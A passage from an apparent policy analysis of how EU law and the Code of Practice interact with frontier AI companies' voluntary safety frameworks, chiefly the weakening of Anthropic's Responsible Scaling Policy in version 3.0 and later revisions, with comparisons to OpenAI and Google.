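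The objection's weak point is that Google's single document is not especially demanding, particularly on governance and outside experts. A company may commit to less when it writes one text for every purpose and knows that regulators will read it. So the number of documents probably matters less than whether the legal document is precise and covers every release. OpenAI's legal document does reasonably well on coverage but is imprecise, at least on manipulation.

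### What Anthropic's voluntary policy gave up

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy two months after it published its compliance document. The rewrite is a test case for what happens when a company weakens its voluntary policy while a compliance document is in force.

Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the company had put the safeguards for that threshold in place. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary.

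Williams and Freund show that the promise always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it would also make the case for regulation to the US government.

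Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt.

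Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises at least to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, regardless of what other developers do. The earlier policy required stronger security for more capable models, roughly at the fourth level of RAND's scale, which is meant to stop theft by states. The new policy only recommends that level of security for the industry as a whole.

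Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two scenarios, both involving a model that crosses its threshold for automated research. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and in that case Anthropic has to match their standard. Neither promise applies if several companies are racing and one of them has poor safeguards, which is the most worrying situation and a fairly likely one.

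The policy partly offsets these losses. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost.

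Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to view it more positively. They thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. Their concern that competitors would use the change as an excuse deserves more weight. The weakened pledges at OpenAI, Google and Meta are consistent with that concern, although the timing does not prove that these companies followed Anthropic.

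The later versions did not restore the promise. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may still pause in situations outside its two scenarios. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over external review, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report, but it also reduced who must receive the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The same version narrowed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

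### Whether the law set a floor

The table compares what Anthropic dropped in version 3.0 with its own descriptions of the compliance document and with the Code.

| Dropped from the voluntary policy | Anthropic's compliance document | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Radiological and nuclear risks | Covers them | Requires companies to cover them |
| Cyber operations, a capability under "active assessment" | Covers cyber offence as a full risk category | Requires measurable tiers |
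| Safeguards for two capability levels ahead | Contains tiers and an "approach to mitigations" | Requires an outline of safeguards for each tier, including one not yet reached |
| The implied promise to pause | Not mentioned in Anthropic's descriptions | Allows a company to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| Security against states at higher levels | Protects weights, but the descriptions name no attackers | Sets a minimum against insiders and non-state attackers only |

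EU law clearly set a minimum range of risks that developers must assess. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its voluntary policy without explaining why, but it still has to assess them. The law also goes further than Anthropic's old policy by requiring it to assess cyber offence, which that policy had never made a formal category. California's law also covers CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, so most of these requirements would remain if the EU rule disappeared.

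The compliance document may also have made the cuts easier. With its legal duties set out there, Anthropic could limit the voluntary policy to the threats it considered most important. The law kept the other threats covered, so Anthropic had one less reason to include them in the voluntary policy.

OpenAI's documents show a weaker version of the same pattern. When the company stopped tracking persuasion, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, described key risk areas as "downgraded and excluded". The law brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents, but the compliance document sets no tiers for it.

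The minimum requirement for pausing comes from the Code, not from Anthropic's public statements about its compliance document. The Code does not excuse a company from reducing unacceptable risks because its competitors are reckless. In that respect it is stricter than even the old voluntary policy, which had an exception for competitors. But Anthropic chooses its own acceptance criteria. It could try to include a comparison with competitors, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether such criteria satisfy the Act. Since a company can split a release by region, the minimum requirement is firm only for models offered in the EU.

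The Code's requirement to defend against insiders should also benefit users outside the EU, because model weights need the same protection everywhere. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its main security standard covered, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at the level the standard covered. Two months later, the Code made defence against insiders part of its minimum, which gives Anthropic a legal reason to defend against people its voluntary standard left out. There is no such minimum for defence against attacks by states.

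Developers can still voluntarily do more than the law requires. On 18 November, OpenAI published a new framework for managing safety over a model's whole lifecycle. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its newest model by at least six weeks at the end of that month. Anthropic also plans not to use each new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. The Code requires no fixed waiting period, and a delay in training affects every market at once.

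Such measures last only as long as the company wants them to. Martino Lena gives the example of outside testing. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute before release, then committed itself to embedded outside evaluators a few days later. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but she thinks regulators should be doing what is now left to companies' good faith. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself proposed a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a much more capable model to improve its successors. Regulators could extend the wait.
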